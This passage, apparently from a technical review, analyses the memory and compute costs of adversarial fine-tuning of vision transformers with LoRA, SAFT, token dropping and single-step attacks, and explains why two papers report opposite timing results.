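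The absolute saving is much larger for big models. For a vision model with 5.9 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues estimate that full fine-tuning with Adam needs 87.9 GiB and SAFT needs 45.6 GiB, again without activations. SAFT computes a gradient for every weight before discarding most of them, and the estimate includes memory for holding all of these gradients at once. LoRA, which doesn't compute gradients for the original weights, would need about 27 GiB if it trained the same share of parameters as in ViT-B. LoRA may therefore use less memory than SAFT on large models, even though it used more on ViT-B.

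Batch size also affects how much memory is saved in language models. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, LoRA lowered peak memory by about 40% with small batches but only about 15% with larger ones. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) cites a test with a batch size of one, where Llama-2-7B needed about 60 GB for full fine-tuning and 23 GB with LoRA, which just fits on a 24 GB consumer GPU. These tests used ordinary training, but He and colleagues' small activation edits also cut memory by more than half in adversarial training of language models.

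### Why freezing the backbone saves so little time

Let $F$ be the cost of one forward pass. Nearly all the arithmetic in a transformer comes from multiplying by weight matrices, and training uses each matrix $W$ in up to three ways:

$$y=Wx,\qquad \bar x=W^\top\bar y,\qquad \bar W=\bar y\,x^\top$$

Training a layer involves three operations. The first computes the layer's output, the second passes the gradient back to its input, and the third computes the gradient for the weights. Each takes the same number of multiplications, so each requires about the same amount of arithmetic, $F$, over the whole network. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* uses this count to show that LoRA needs slightly more than two-thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning in ordinary training, because it skips the third operation for the frozen weights.

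Adversarial training changes the balance. An attack step needs a forward pass and the gradient at the pixels, which cost $2F$. A $k$-step attack therefore costs $2kF$, whatever the defender trains. The update that follows costs $3F$ for all the weights and about $2F$ with a frozen backbone, so freezing saves

$$\frac{(2k+3)F-(2k+2)F}{(2k+3)F}=\frac{1}{2k+3}$$

of the total. This is 33% without an attack but only 4% with ten steps.

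| Training with a ten-step attack | Attack | Update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | $20F$ | $3F$ | $23F$ |
| Small update, frozen backbone | $20F$ | $2F$ | $22F$ |
| Head only | $20F$ | $F$ | $21F$ |
| All weights, with unneeded gradients in the attack | $30F$ | $3F$ | $33F$ |

The last row describes a plausible inefficiency. In common software, the standard gradient command computes gradients for every trainable parameter as well as for the pixels. If the attack code uses this command, it computes ten sets of weight gradients and discards them. With a frozen backbone, the software skips almost all of this work, so LoRA appears to save a third of the time.

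LoRA's matrices also add computation to each pass, about 5.5% at rank 32 in ViT-B. This raises $22F$ to about $23.3F$, slightly more than full fine-tuning. The program could avoid most of this increase by merging $BA$ into $W$ before each attack and separating them for the update, but FullLoRA's modules cannot be merged this way.

Training only the upper layers also saves much less time in adversarial training than in ordinary training. In *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, Ko (2025) updated selected columns of the weight matrices in Llama-2-7B. Restricting the updates to the upper three-quarters of the layers cut training from 6 hours 4 minutes to 5 hours 16 minutes with almost the same exam score, because the backward pass can stop at the lowest trained layer. In adversarial training, the attack's backward pass has to continue to the pixels, so even training only the head takes $21F$ of computation.

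### Why two papers report opposite results

Yuan et al. and Wang et al. both report how long 40 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning take for ViT-B on CIFAR-10. Wang et al. extrapolated their hours from the time per step.

| Method | Yuan and colleagues, hours | Wang and colleagues, seconds per step | Wang and colleagues, hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 11.17 | 1.118 | 4.86 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 8.10 | 1.629 | 7.08 |
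| FullLoRA | 8.39 | – | – |
| SAFT | – | 1.114 | 4.84 |
| Patch embedding only | 7.42 | – | – |

SAFT takes as long as full fine-tuning because it computes all the same gradients. The results differ for LoRA, which was 27% faster than full fine-tuning in the first paper and 46% slower in the second. On ImageNet, Yuan and colleagues found the same 27% saving, with LoRA taking 151 hours and full fine-tuning taking 207.

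The time savings in the first paper could be explained by attack code that computes gradients it does not need. Yuan and colleagues trained with a ten-step attack. With that attack, training with a frozen backbone and no added modules should take 67% as long as full fine-tuning if the code computes the unneeded gradients, and 96% as long if it does not. Training only the patch embedding is close to freezing the whole backbone, and it took 66% as long as full fine-tuning, or 68% on Imagenette.

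The match is good, but the paper does not report which gradients the attack code computes, so this remains a possible explanation. If it is right, a small code change could cut full fine-tuning from $33F$ to $23F$ without changing the trained model. It would then take about 7.8 hours, slightly less than LoRA.

The same explanation cannot account for LoRA being slower in the second paper. Training with a frozen backbone should never take longer than full fine-tuning, so LoRA's modules must have added at least 46% to the training time. In the first paper, LoRA took only 9% longer than training the patch embedding alone.

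The modules can add far more running time than their arithmetic alone requires. *LoRAFusion* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding LoRA to a frozen layer of width 4,096 lowered its speed by about 40% in the forward pass and 36% in the backward pass. The slowdown was nearly the same at ranks 16 and 32. The low-rank multiplications do little arithmetic for each value they read, so the GPU spends most of the added time moving large activations in and out of memory. Memory traffic with LoRA was 2.64 times that of the frozen layer alone.

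Ko attributes LoRA's slowdown to the GPU running the added layers one after another. For GPT-2 medium, a forward pass took 48.7 milliseconds with LoRA and 27.5 with full fine-tuning, while a backward pass took 44.7 with LoRA and 36.1 with full fine-tuning. LoRA slows the forward pass more, and a ten-step attack adds ten forward passes to every update.

The size of this overhead depends on the software and may also depend on the GPU. *Run LoRA Run* (Cherniuk, Mikhalev and Oseledets, 2023) made LoRA training up to 28% faster by choosing a better order for the same multiplications. Zhu and colleagues combined several operations into one and sped up LoRA layers by 27% on average. Wang and colleagues used an RTX 4090, which does more than twice as much arithmetic per second as the RTX 3090 in the other paper but has similar memory bandwidth, so memory traffic would slow it down relatively more.

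The number of trained parameters is a poor guide to training time. Aurora trains far fewer parameters than LoRA, but in the tests of Yuan and colleagues it took 11.48 hours, longer than full fine-tuning, because it adds many matrix multiplications. Training with prompt tokens was also slow. Eskandar and colleagues trained ADAPT-CE for 20 epochs in 18 hours and a full model with the standard loss for 40 epochs in 11 hours, so ADAPT-CE took more than three times as long per epoch. They expect the extra tokens to increase computation only slightly, and ADAPT's additional clean loss adds at most $3F$, so much of the difference probably comes from the implementation.

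### Single-step attacks

Most of the computation goes into the attack, so shortening it saves far more time than freezing weights does. With a one-step attack, full adversarial fine-tuning takes $5F$ instead of $23F$. Freezing the backbone lowers this by 20% to $4F$, at least in arithmetic operations.

The usual method, fast adversarial training, starts from a large random perturbation and takes a single FGSM step. Its main risk is catastrophic overfitting, in which the model suddenly loses robustness to multi-step attacks while still resisting the one-step attack used in training. A single step relies on the loss being almost linear within the perturbation budget. The model can learn to curve the loss so that the step produces a harmless perturbation and misses harmful ones nearby.

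Wu, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers*, applied this method to nineteen transformers on ImageNet. Training was unstable, and accuracy sometimes dropped to zero when they repeated the same run. Larger models were not always more robust. CaiT-S36, one of the largest, gradually got worse after a certain point, while Swin-B trained steadily. The researchers trained all the weights from scratch, so the results may not carry over to LoRA on a pretrained backbone.

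Eskandar and colleagues tried a single-step method with prompt tokens, using stronger random noise to prevent overfitting. The model reached 77.95% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 0.1% under PGD-10. But the training attack did not account for the prompts, so the single step may not be the cause of the low robustness.

### Dropping tokens

Wu and colleagues' attention-guided adversarial training (AGAT) also reduces the computation in each pass, by removing tokens that have little influence on the others. In ViT-B, each attention block keeps the 90% of tokens that receive the most attention, so the last of the 12 layers processes $0.9^{11}$, or 31%, of the tokens. The average over all layers is 60%. Since computation in ViT-B is almost proportional to the number of tokens, AGAT saves about 40% of it. At test time the model uses every token.

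On ImageNet, AGAT cut single-step training of ViT-B from 86 to 56 hours by dropping tokens. Accuracy under PGD-100 at 4/255 was 34.78%, compared with 33.39% when no tokens were dropped. Dropping tokens at random to save the same computation gave only 30.01%. The tokens that AGAT drops mostly show background, so the attack loses little useful gradient.

Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 gave a less favourable result. Yuan and colleagues combined AGAT with LoRA and FullLoRA on ViT-B.

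| Method | Hours | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 11.17 | 82.83% | 48.26% |
| FullLoRA | 8.39 | 87.16% | 46.97% |
| All weights, AGAT | 5.76 | 87.42% | 42.86% |
| LoRA, AGAT | 3.81 | 86.34% | 39.68% |
| FullLoRA, AGAT | 3.93 | 89.47% | 41.03% |

FullLoRA with AGAT took about a third as long as full fine-tuning but lost 7.2 points of robust accuracy. Most of the loss came from AGAT, which lowered robust accuracy by 5.4 points by itself, while FullLoRA alone lowered it by 1.3. The two losses were also roughly additive on CIFAR-100, where the combination scored 22.54%, compared with 27.49% for full fine-tuning.

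It is unclear why AGAT lost robustness here and not on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 images are small and have less background to discard, but AGAT also lost seven points on Imagenette, whose images are larger. The budget of 8/255 was twice the largest Wu and colleagues used, and 40 epochs may be too few for a pretrained model to adapt to missing tokens.

Using fewer attack steps would be a simpler way to save time. By the count above, training all weights with a four-step attack takes $11F$, about half as much as with a ten-step attack. Yuan and colleagues do not include this baseline, so their results do not show whether dropping tokens is a better use of the same training time.
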